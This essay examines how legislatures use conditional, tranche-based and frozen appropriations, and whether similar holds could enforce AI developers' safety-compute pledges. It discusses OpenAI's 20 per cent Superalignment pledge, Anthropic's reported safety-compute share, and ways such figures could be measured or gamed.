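# Conditional and Tranche-Based Appropriation as a Control on AI Safety and Compute Budgets

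## How budgets are voted and released, and the case for copying this at AI developers

A conditional appropriation is money that a legislature approves for a stated purpose but bars the government from spending, in whole or in part, until someone meets a condition, such as filing a report. Legislatures also release money in tranches, or successive installments, with a review before each. They sometimes freeze money, forbidding its use until they lift the freeze. These controls work because public officials may spend only what the legislature has allowed.

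Companies that build advanced AI have promised to spend money or computing power on making their systems safe. The best-known promise is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Placing the kind of hold on these companies' budgets that legislatures use might make them keep such promises, and might also limit what they spend on training ever stronger models. Whether it would do either depends on how legislative holds work in detail, which is easiest to see by following one sum from the vote to the audit.

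### From the vote to the audit

*Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016), a handbook that courts sometimes cite, describes an appropriation as legal authority to commit the government and to draw on the Treasury, for given purposes, within a given period and up to a given amount. The handbook comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for the US Congress. If Congress votes $100 million for a year of research at a federal laboratory, it grants this authority, and the vote itself moves no cash.

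At this stage, Congress can refuse to vote the money or can attach conditions to it. The executive cannot make up the shortfall from other sources, because the Constitution allows no withdrawal from the Treasury without an appropriation. In *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, a legal survey for the Congressional Research Service, Stiff (2020) treats Congress's exclusive control over access to the Treasury as the striking feature of the arrangement. Eighteenth-century English kings had considerable independence because they could draw on revenues that Parliament had granted them for life. US agencies lack that freedom because a statute requires them to pay the money they receive for the government into the Treasury, unless Congress has let them keep it, as it has with visitors' fees at national parks.

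Before the laboratory can use any of its $100 million, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, must apportion it, which means dividing it in writing by period (usually by quarter) or by activity. If OMB splits the sum evenly, the laboratory may commit $25 million in the first quarter. The agency then allots its share to particular officials, who may commit money only within that delegation. Oral approval from OMB is not enough. Stiff cites a 1993 GAO decision against an agency that relied on it to commit money beyond its apportionment, even though written approval followed soon after. OMB can also hold part of the sum in reserve, but only for contingencies, for savings or where a statute provides for it, and the president must report each reserve to Congress. According to the IMF's *Guidelines for Public Expenditure Management*, finance ministries in some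 Commonwealth countries do something similar through monthly or quarterly warrants. Apportionment is meant to make the money last the year. Unlike a tranche, it does not require the laboratory to earn its second-quarter money.

The laboratory now signs a $10 million contract for equipment. This is an obligation, a definite commitment that creates a legal liability for the government. The IMF (2007), in a note on commitment controls, calls commitment "the critical stage of the expenditure process" and advises governments to put their limits there, since a limit on later cash payments leaves them with unpaid bills. According to GAO, when an agency uses special authority to sign a contract before an appropriation, Congress has little practical choice but to provide the money, and if it refused, the supplier could most likely recover the money in court. Spending is therefore best refused before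 the contract is signed. In the United States, the official who lacks the allotted funds is responsible for refusing. In French-style systems, the finance ministry also checks a commitment against the appropriation before the spending ministry may enter into it.

After delivery, the agency compares the goods with the contract, and a certifying officer, who must check that the proposed payment is lawful, approves the bill. French practice also bars whoever orders the equipment from authorising the payment. Refusing payment at this point can stop an unlawful or fraudulent bill, but it cannot cancel a valid debt.

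In the last step, GAO and the agency's inspector general audit the spending. By then they cannot stop it, but they can report it to Congress before the next vote. If the laboratory has not committed all of the $100 million by the end of the year, it cannot use the rest for new purposes. The account stays open for five more years to pay old bills, then closes, and any remaining balance is cancelled.

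### Why an official may not spend first and ask later

For much of the nineteenth century, officials evaded these limits by signing contracts they had no money for. An agency would spend a year's appropriation in a few months and then ask for more, and Congress could either pay or let the service stop. GAO calls such commitments "coercive deficiencies". Stiff recounts a 1905 complaint in the House that the Navy had spent its annual appropriation in less than six months, partly because it used $500,000 meant for ship upkeep to buy gun sights.

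Congress's remedy was the Antideficiency Act, which began as a provision of 1870 and grew in stages. The Department of Justice (2001) described it as one of several means by which Congress enforces the constitutional rule. Under its core provision, in the United States Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, no federal officer or employee may make or authorise spending, or an obligation, "exceeding an amount available in an appropriation". Nor may they commit the government to pay before an appropriation exists, unless a law allows it. Another section, the United States Code's *Prohibited obligations and expenditures* (2014), extends the ban to anything beyond an apportionment. A laboratory director who signs for $30 million in the first quarter breaks the law if that quarter's apportionment is smaller, even though Congress has voted the laboratory $100 million for the year.

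The Justice Department and GAO both read "available" in the Antideficiency Act to mean legally available. Stiff reports that, on this reading, an official who spends in breach of a cap or condition in the appropriation act violates the Antideficiency Act even if the agency has plenty of money left. When the condition is in some other statute, GAO still finds a violation but the department does not, so it is better to put a condition in the act that grants the money.

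In 1884, Congress also barred agencies from accepting unauthorised voluntary services, after it ended up paying people whom the Interior Department's Indian Office had taken on without funds. Such services tend to lead to claims for payment. The law makes an exception for emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. This law is the basis for US government shutdowns. If Congress does nothing and an appropriation lapses, spending stops, and agencies furlough all staff except those whom an exception covers.

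Punishment is much rarer than the Act's wording suggests. Violators face discipline up to dismissal and, if they acted knowingly and wilfully, a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Yet Stiff (2020) found no sign that anyone had ever been prosecuted under the Act. Agencies that discipline violators tend to choose a reprimand or counselling, and they usually promise to change their procedures. The head of the agency must by law report each violation immediately to the president and Congress. That duty and the checks before signature and payment probably account for more of the Act's effect than the threat of prison. The Act only sets a ceiling on spending. A separate statute covers impoundment, the executive's refusal to spend what Congress has voted.

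### A developer's budget in the same terms

The largest item in an AI developer's budget is compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power used to train models and run them for customers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that compute made up more than half of total expenses at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai for all or part of 2025, and about 70 per cent at Anthropic. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), which covers the prospectus for the company's public share offering.

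That bill covers very different activities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that $2.38 billion of it went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for running its products, whereas research and training had taken the larger share the year before.

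R&D compute is the computing capacity that a developer uses for research and training, excluding service to customers. Safety compute is the part of R&D compute used for work whose main aim is to make AI systems safer, such as experiments on detecting deception in a model. Capability compute is the rest, and it is used mainly to make models more capable. If total R&D compute is fixed, increasing one reduces the other by the same amount. Anthropic's half-year figure of $5.93 billion is slightly broader than R&D compute because it includes everyday internal use. One per cent of that figure would be about $59 million.

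Capability compute includes more than the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, so a limit on final runs alone would have left most of it unrestricted. Safety compute is even harder for outsiders to see. Epoch AI's breakdown has lines for R&D compute, running models, staff and other costs, but none for safety.

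The public stages have rough counterparts inside an AI developer. Management, overseen by a board of directors, plans how to divide money and chips between training, serving customers and safety work. The board's approval of that plan is the closest equivalent to an appropriation. Giving teams their chip time over the year corresponds, more loosely, to apportionment and allotment. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split. Managers can presumably shift capacity from a safety team to a training run by internal decision. A federal agency may move money between projects within one appropriation, but it needs a statute to move money from one appropriation to another.

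AI developers take on obligations for compute early. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the hardware they use. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's further commitments at roughly $800 billion. By the time the chips are running, the company owes the money, and the only open question is who gets to use them. A rented chip that stands idle this week cannot do double work the next, so unused compute is a little like an appropriation about to expire at the end of the year. Payment and audit follow as in any business, but a financial auditor checks whether the accounts are accurate and has no particular reason to ask whether a safety team received its chips.

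The biggest difference is who oversees the spender. Congress and the laboratory are separate institutions, with OMB between them and a criminal statute backing the arrangement. At an AI developer, a manager who overruns an internal allocation answers to other managers, and above them to a board on which executives may sit. Anthropic's unusual structure gives a trust a role in its governance, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

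### The argument for copying the design

The proposal is to place a control on the developer's budget similar to the one on the laboratory's Treasury funds. The developer promises a certain amount of safety spending. A purse-holder, meaning a person or body that can release or withhold money or compute, releases the developer's budget in tranches. Before each tranche, it checks whether the developer spent what it had promised during the last one. If the developer did not, the purse-holder delays the next tranche. A developer that wants the next tranche will then keep its promise, much as an agency that wants the rest of its appropriation files the report that Congress has asked for. To limit training, the developer would promise to keep its capability compute under a ceiling, and the purse-holder would check compliance before each tranche in the same way.

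For this to follow, five things have to be true.

1. **The promise is precise enough to check.** It has to name an amount, a period and a purpose, as an appropriation does, so that two honest people with the same records would agree on whether the developer had kept it.
2. **The purse-holder can verify the spending before the next release.** An audit that arrives a year later may embarrass the developer, but by then the purse-holder has handed over the tranche that was supposed to depend on it.
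3. **Someone other than the spender controls release.** The laboratory cannot vote its own appropriation or approve its own apportionment. A chief executive who could unlock the next tranche alone would be under no more constraint than before.
4. **What the purse-holder withholds is something the spender wants.** An agency wants its appropriation. In a developer's case the thing withheld might be cash, chips or permission to start a training run, and it need not be the safety money itself.
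5. **The purse-holder will in fact withhold it.** Legal power is not enough. In the days of coercive deficiencies Congress had every right to refuse the extra money, and it paid because refusing would have shut down services that it wanted to keep.

The argument needs all five, and it fails differently depending on which is missing. If whoever controls the money cannot verify what developers did, they will sometimes freeze the budget of a developer that kept its word and release money to one that did not. If they know what happened but are afraid to act, the developer can spend as it likes.

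## What developers promised to spend on safety, and how it can be measured

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge is a useful test of whether developers make promises that whoever controls the budget could check, because it specified a percentage, the total it applied to, and a time period.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, its term for the problem of how people could keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The pledge came with the launch of a research team called Superalignment, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the problem.

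About six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that it received far less than the promised 20% of compute (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said the team drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which management reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. By the time Kahn's article appeared in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike had both resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

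Apart from Leike, these people spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs and others because departing staff had to sign agreements that put their equity at risk if they criticised the company. Five said that access to chips got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of chips from the start. But all of them confirmed the size of the gap, and Leike's complaint fits their account. This is strong evidence about one team's allocation, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI as a whole spent on the problem.

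OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did reply to Leike on X, where they wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model and emphasised testing models under development. OpenAI has a better defence in its 2023 announcement, where it promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and described the new team as its "chief basic research bet", with many other teams expected to contribute. On that wording, compute that another team used for superintelligence alignment counts towards the 20 per cent, so a shortfall in one team's budget does not prove that the company broke its word.

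OpenAI has since described the 20 per cent as covering safety work across the whole company. The announcement does not support this. In it, OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. Counting that existing work would make the pledge much easier to meet, because OpenAI would have met part of it on the day it was made.

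### What the wording left open

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 equal units of computing capacity by July 2023. If the pledge meant 20 per cent each year for four years, the team should have had 20 units running throughout, or 80 unit-years. If it meant 5 per cent a year, the team should have had 5 units throughout, or 20 unit-years. The same source also raised the possibility that OpenAI might provide 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. That also comes to 20 unit-years, but the team would have had almost no compute until the last year.

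Growth makes the differences larger. If OpenAI's total triples to 300 units, 20 units are only 6.7 per cent of it, but someone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of whatever OpenAI had at any given time would expect 60. The South China Morning Post encouraged that reading by leaving out the words "to date" when it paraphrased the pledge, so a reader could easily think it included compute that OpenAI had yet to acquire.

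The table compares these readings, assuming that OpenAI's total grows from 100 units in the first year to 150, 200 and then 300.

| What "20 per cent" means | Units in year one | Unit-years over four years | Share of OpenAI's total in year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 80 | 6.7% |
| 5 per cent of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 20 | 1.7% |
| 1 per cent of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17 per cent | 1 | 20 | 5.7% |
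| 20 per cent of each year's total | 20 | 150 | 20% |

A researcher who expected a fifth of each year's total would expect seven and a half times as much compute as a manager who planned on 5 per cent of the 2023 amount. Both could cite the announcement, although the manager would have the stronger case for using the 2023 amount as the base.

Back-loading, where a developer leaves most of what it promised until late in the term, would give whoever controls the budget the most trouble. A developer could provide 1 per cent a year until the summer of 2026 and say that it was on schedule. Kahn's article appeared less than eleven months into a four-year term, so on this reading OpenAI had not yet broken its promise, although a large delivery looked unlikely once the team was gone. An annual appropriation avoids this problem because it expires at the end of the year.

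The word "secured" also leaves it unclear which chips the percentage applies to. If OpenAI had already contracted in mid-2023 for machines due in 2025, a fifth of what it had secured would have been more than a fifth of what it could use at the time. Epoch AI notes that Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but do not allocate all of them to their frontier AI labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. A promise of 20 per cent from either lab would mean little unless it specified whether the base was all the company's chips or only those allocated to the lab.

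Better drafting could fix most of this. A developer could promise to devote at least a stated amount of computing capacity to superintelligence alignment in every quarter until a given date, counting work by any team but excluding product monitoring. It could state the amount in H100-equivalents, which express mixed hardware as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. This wording would define the amount, the base and the period, but not which projects qualify as alignment research.

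### Anthropic's week in July

In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post with figures on how much of its research AI now performs, how closely it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. In the one week sampled for the compute figures, 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the company's definition of safety work included alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluations, among other things.

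Some projects advance safety and capability equally. Anthropic counted their compute as capability work and therefore called its figures conservative, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This is a sensible rule, and it works against the company's interest in looking careful. But Anthropic still decides which projects qualify. If a manager judges that a project is 51 per cent about safety, all of its compute presumably counts as safety work.

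Anthropic's 6 per cent and OpenAI's 20 per cent are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's is a share of all the compute it had secured, including what it would use to serve customers, while Anthropic's is a share of R&D compute alone. Training, research and internal use took about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, or at least $5.93 billion. If the July share had also applied throughout that half-year, safety work would have cost Anthropic roughly $356 million, or about 4 per cent of the full bill. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's share to a different period and uses dollars as a stand-in for chip time.

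Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12 per cent, which journalists have interpreted in two ways. Soni took it to be the safety share within research that AI itself carries out, as did Infobae, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven research accounted for 12 per cent of all R&D compute, a measure of automation rather than safety. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that between 6 and 12 per cent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

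The Reuters account is probably right. Three other outlets agree with it, and Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. But all of them were summarising the same post, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate checks would be.

If 12 per cent is the safety share of AI-driven research, and AI-driven research uses a share *a* of R&D compute, then safety work within it uses 0.12*a* of all R&D compute. That cannot be more than the 0.06 that all safety work uses, so *a* is at most one half. If *a* were a quarter, safety work within AI-driven research would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points. The other 3 would come from the remaining three-quarters of R&D compute, where the safety share would be 4 per cent. None of this follows if EconoTimes is right. A developer that promised 10 per cent of "AI research compute" to safety could also claim success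 by counting only the AI-driven part.

A single week is also a small sample. Safety work's share of compute can vary from week to week, because a large training run can take up much of a developer's capacity. Suppose safety work gets 6 per cent of R&D compute in a quiet week, then 3 per cent in each of the next three weeks during a large run. The average for the month is 3.75 per cent, but a developer that chose its sample week after seeing the records could truthfully report 6 per cent. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a purse-holder would want figures for the whole period, or at least for a week that somebody else had picked.

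Measuring safety spending in compute also leaves out staff. Business Today reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Interpretability researchers who spend months on a small model may use very little chip time. A minimum set in compute gives a developer some credit for running a safety experiment at ten times the scale it needs, but none for hiring these researchers. Anthropic also concedes that the industry has no standard method for these measurements. It plans to publish its own measurements regularly and to have independent evaluators embedded in the company monitor them.

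For now the 6 per cent comes from a blog post. Figures in a prospectus are held to a stricter standard, because investors can sue over false statements. But the figures the press has reported from Anthropic's prospectus lump safety research, model training and everyday internal use together in a single remainder. All of this work shares the same pool of compute, so an outsider cannot separate it by looking at which machines the company rents.

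Only limited comparison with other developers is possible. Epoch AI has estimated the computing capacity that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI used or rented at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Those estimates could provide the total for calculating safety's share of compute, but they do not show how much compute went to safety.

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wants developers to compare perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is relevant to limits on capability compute, though it doesn't measure safety spending. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, welcomed it as a better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration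 seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer could therefore stay under a fixed ceiling on capability compute and still get a stronger model each year. Mowshowitz objects that perplexity misses at least half the picture, since it covers only pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Scores also vary with the data and with how a developer splits text into pieces, which makes them hard to compare between companies.

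### Where safety research ends

Many projects make a model both safer and more capable. One of the alignment techniques OpenAI named in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The technique can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it also makes the model more useful to paying customers.

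How a developer classifies such projects can affect its reported safety share more than the work it does. For example, a developer might divide 100 units of R&D compute as follows: four for safety research that has no other use, four for work that is mainly for safety but also improves capability, four for work that serves both equally, and 88 for capability alone. It would report 12 per cent if it counted everything with some safety purpose, but 8 per cent if it classified projects by their main aim and, like Anthropic, excluded ties.

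Dean and Larsen (2026) draw a stricter line in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes slowing AI development by limiting the compute that goes into it. They class anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Under their rule, the same developer reports 4 per cent. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little so long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute it has not classed as capability work.

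The most careful attempt at a definition is by Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, and that would still work after companies had reframed their projects to escape it. They reject the simplest option, counting everything an AI company does as capability work, because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute on safety and on giving the public access to models. Their compromise is to err on the side of counting too much, since they argue that counting a harmless project as capability work does much less harm than letting a real capability project through. They also treat jobs that use very little compute as negligible, which spares an auditor many small disputes.

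Counting doubtful projects as capability work suits both a minimum for safety and a ceiling on capability, because in either case the developer gains nothing by calling a training run "alignment". But a team that finds an alignment method that also makes models more useful gets no safety credit for the compute. A developer short of its safety minimum would therefore have a reason to move researchers off such methods, even if they were the most promising ones.

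Some work is neither capability work nor safety work. Westover and Sheffield, for example, would leave some narrow product development out of the capability total. A developer could therefore cut its capability compute, use the freed chips for product features, and do no more safety research than before.

### Meeting the target on paper

A developer could reach a safety target in several ways without doing more safety research. The information an auditor would need to detect this depends on the method.

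Dean and Larsen describe the records most fully. They would have each company log every computing job with the GPU-hours it used, its owner, the type of chip and the time it ran. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their invented example, capability R&D takes 64 per cent of all compute, other R&D 4 per cent, serving customers 19 per cent, customer use that feeds back into training 2 per cent, and classifiers that detect misuse 4 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent is idle.

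The easiest way to cheat is for a manager to label an experiment on training methods as reliability research. The total would not reveal this, so an auditor needs to examine individual projects. Dean and Larsen suggest that a company publish descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute outside the capability category is really capability work, 30 draws have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only a fiftieth is, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. Both figures assume that the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project. A short description by the people who ran the project is poor evidence for judging this. The code and the links to later jobs are better, because they show whether the results were used in the next model.

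A developer can also count product moderation as safety spending. Every company that sells access to a model runs filters against misuse, and their cost rises with sales. In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capability R&D is 5.9 per cent of all R&D compute. If the company added its misuse classifiers to both the numerator and the denominator, the share would rise to 11.1 per cent with no new experiments. Ghaffary's phrase "safety monitoring" shows how easily even a careful reader can conflate moderation with safety research. To separate them, an auditor needs a log that records monitoring separately and links each monitoring job to the work it monitors, as Dean and Larsen propose.

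A developer could also fill the safety team's share with old chips. If it has 20 old chips and 80 new ones, each of which does four times the work of an old one, it can give the safety team all the old ones and announce that safety has 20 per cent of its chips. The team would have 5.9 per cent of the computing capacity. An auditor can correct for this if the log records the chip type and the company discloses the ratios it uses to compare chips. Time on machines that nobody else wants at that moment is harder to value. A safety team might receive its full quota of hours at night and at weekends, on condition that its jobs stop whenever a training run needs the machines. The times in the log would give some sign of this, but the auditor would also want to know whose jobs get interrupted.

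A developer can also raise safety's reported share by hiding capability work. If it uses 6 of 100 units of compute for safety, moving 40 units of capability work out of sight raises the share to 10 per cent. It might rent capacity through another company, or buy access to a competitor's model and use that for the research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore has auditors check both that the compute they can see follows the company's claimed split and that the company is not using other compute they cannot see. The company's own logs show little about hidden compute. If a developer rents its hardware, an auditor could compare the logs with what suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave delivered and billed. A company that builds its own data centres has no such independent record.

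In the last method, a developer uses new safety compute for work that it would have done anyway. This requires no false entry, because money and chips are fungible, so one dollar or GPU-hour can replace another. Suppose a developer already uses 8 units of compute for safety and promises 10 more for a new team. It moves the existing projects into the new team and adds 2 units. The team has its promised 10 units, but total safety compute has risen from 8 to 10, when the public expected 18. OpenAI addressed this risk by stating that its new team's work was additional to its existing work. But it did not say how much compute the existing work used, so nobody outside could have noticed if that amount had fallen.

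To catch this, an auditor needs records from before the promise, and even those may not be enough. If a developer's total compute triples from 100 units to 300 and it keeps safety at 8 per cent, safety compute rises from 8 units to 24 even without a promise. An auditor comparing the two years would see a large increase but could not tell how much of it the promise had caused. A more practical target is all safety compute as a share of all R&D compute, because the auditor then needs to check only whether the share is high enough. The developer will still get credit for tests it had to run before selling a model, unless the promise excludes them.

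Dean and Larsen also want false reports to have consequences. They would begin with the safety framework that developers publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later move to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They warn that even then executives might lie, staff might deceive the executives, and people might gradually choose more convenient labels without meaning to cheat. But they think legal exposure would make a chief executive and board want to be sure of the numbers, which would lead the company to check itself.

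Reports every two weeks would be frequent enough for a purse-holder. If a developer sets its compute budgets quarterly, as OpenAI did when it had a Superalignment team, about six reports would arrive before each new allocation. The reports' accuracy is a bigger worry. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a company with a strong reason to cheat, but they argue that further safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Reports that accurate would be enough to show whether the slowdown in their example had happened, because capability work there falls from 66 per cent of all compute to 20 per cent.

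A minimum for safety compute is much more sensitive to measurement error. Non-capability R&D is 4 per cent of all compute in Dean and Larsen's example, and Anthropic's July figure works out to about the same share. If an auditor can be wrong by 6 percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than the amount being measured. An error of 6 per cent of capability R&D would still be nearly 4 points of total compute, enough to make safety compute look almost twice its actual size. With methods of this accuracy, an auditor could confirm that a developer had cut its capability compute by half, but probably not that it had raised safety from 6 to 8 per cent of its research.

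## Conditional appropriations and who can lift a freeze

Figures on a developer's safety compute affect its budget only if some rule ties them to the money. Legislatures have long written such rules for government agencies, and small differences in wording decide who can release the money and when. A conditional appropriation has four parts:

- the amount on hold, which may be the whole appropriation or a percentage of it
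- the event that releases it, such as the delivery of a report
- the judge, meaning whoever decides whether that event has happened
- the default, meaning what happens to the money if nobody acts

Legislators usually specify how much money is withheld and what event releases it. They are often less clear about who decides whether that event has occurred and what happens to the money by default, and most disputes start with these two questions.

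### Holding back part of a budget for a report

US defence bills often withhold money until a report is submitted. Section 216 of a 2026 Senate bill, listed on the legislation-tracking website Bill Sponsor, limits the funds for some instrumentation programmes at a Defense Department test office "pending report on a common architecture for unmanned maritime test instrumentation". Drafters commonly write such limits as a percentage, so the department may spend no more than, say, 75 per cent of the money until it submits the report.

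If a programme with a 75 per cent limit has $40 million for the year, it can use $30 million at once, and the other $10 million is on hold until the report is submitted. Nobody has to judge whether this condition is met, because the committees have either received a report or not. If the report never comes, the $10 million stays on hold until the appropriation expires.

The percentage also determines when the hold starts to restrict spending. The US fiscal year begins on 1 October, so a programme that commits its money evenly reaches 75 per cent at the end of June. Until then, its managers lose nothing by not writing the report. A 50 per cent limit would affect them three months earlier. If they submit the report in mid-September, they have about two weeks to commit the last $10 million. Submitting it only restores their permission to spend the money, and requiring them to spend it would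 take a separate rule.

### Controls that look similar

*Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, collects clauses that members of Congress have proposed over more than a century. Several resemble conditional appropriations but lack one of the four parts.

An earmark directs part of an appropriation to a particular project, and the agency may spend it without meeting any further condition. In 2006, a House committee set aside $229,000 for dairy education in Iowa. The House rejected a member's amendment to bar any money in the bill from going to that purpose. The amendment would have stopped the project but left the total unchanged, so the agency could have spent the $229,000 on other things. A Senate amendment against a $100,000 grading system for catfish would have blocked the project and cut the total. Anyone who wants to limit a developer's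 training compute also has to choose between barring a use and reducing the total, because a developer barred from one use of its chips can still use them for another.

A ceiling is a limit that no later event can lift. In 1949, a Senate amendment barred agencies from using more than 95 per cent of the money in the Treasury and Post Office bill. Like a report clause, the amendment withheld part of the money, but the agencies could do nothing to release the other 5 per cent.

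Congress also limits transfers between purposes. Under one proposal for the 1951 budget, agencies could transfer no more than 5 per cent out of any appropriation in the relevant part of the bill, and no appropriation could grow by more than 5 per cent through transfers. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be a rule against moving a safety team's chips to a training run.

A condition on a grant requires a third party to act, whereas a conditional appropriation holds back the government's own spending. One grant condition, proposed in a 1930s amendment, would have denied money to any state until it had modern safeguards against accidents on highway projects. The Secretary of Agriculture would have both controlled the money and decided whether the safeguards were satisfactory.

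### What the House allows in an appropriation bill

Both chambers of Congress try to keep policy decisions separate from spending decisions. Members may therefore add a limitation to an appropriation bill, but generally not a provision that changes existing law, which they call legislation. A limitation can only forbid a use of the money. For example, the chair rejected a provision in a bill for the 1910 budget that required all material to be American-made, but accepted it once its sponsor reworded it to forbid spending on any other material.

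The chair is more likely to rule conditions out of order. The *Appropriations* chapter of House Practice, the House's procedural manual, lists rulings from 1983 and 1985 against amendments that withheld money unless agencies sent the Appropriations Committee reports that no existing law required. The House rule now forbids amendments that make money contingent on information "not required by law for the period of the appropriation". According to Saturno, words such as "until" and "unless" are grounds for suspicion under a 1923 precedent because they often hide a new duty. In a bill for the 1959 budget, a member tried to block land purchases for an airport road "until after the Administrator of the Federal Aviation Agency shall have consulted" a Virginia county board and offered public hearings. The chair ruled the proposal out of order because no law required the consultation.

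A member who wants a report can therefore first get Congress to require it in ordinary law, then use the appropriation bill to withhold money until the agency delivers it. The main objection no longer applies because the law already requires the information.

The House is even less willing to allow minimum spending requirements. In 1982 the chair struck out a paragraph that made "not less" than a stated sum available for a purpose, ruling that it directed spending rather than limiting it. House Practice also records a 1978 ruling against an amendment that tried to set a minimum by denying money for a programme at less than a certain level, when existing law had left the minimum to an official's discretion. A US appropriation bill can therefore easily include a spending ceiling, but a minimum for safety spending would usually need its own law or a waiver of the rules.

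Saturno reports that for at least two decades the House has taken up most appropriation bills under special rules that waive nearly all such objections. Even without a waiver, a member has to object before the chair will rule. Senators can save an amendment by voting that it is relevant to policy language already in the House bill. The restrictions apply only to general appropriation bills, not to defence policy bills. Once Congress has enacted a condition, it has the full force of law, even if its sponsors broke a rule to get it passed.

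### Why a committee of Congress cannot hold the key

The obvious way to deal with a poor report would be to let a committee release the money only if the report satisfied it. For half a century, Congress gave itself and its committees powers of this kind, known as legislative vetoes. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) traces the first to 1932, when President Hoover offered Congress a veto in return for broad authority to reorganise the government. By the early 1980s, hundreds of statutes contained such vetoes.

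The Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The statute allowed either house of Congress to overturn such a decision by resolution, and the House of Representatives did so. The Court held that this was a legislative act because it changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. Congress can legislate only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A resolution of one house meets neither requirement, and neither does a committee vote.

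Justice White warned in dissent that Congress would now have to write impossibly detailed laws or hand its power to the executive. Fisher, in *The Legislative Veto*, criticised the Court's view of the separation of powers as strained. But two weeks later the Court extended the ruling to vetoes by both houses and made no exception for independent agencies.

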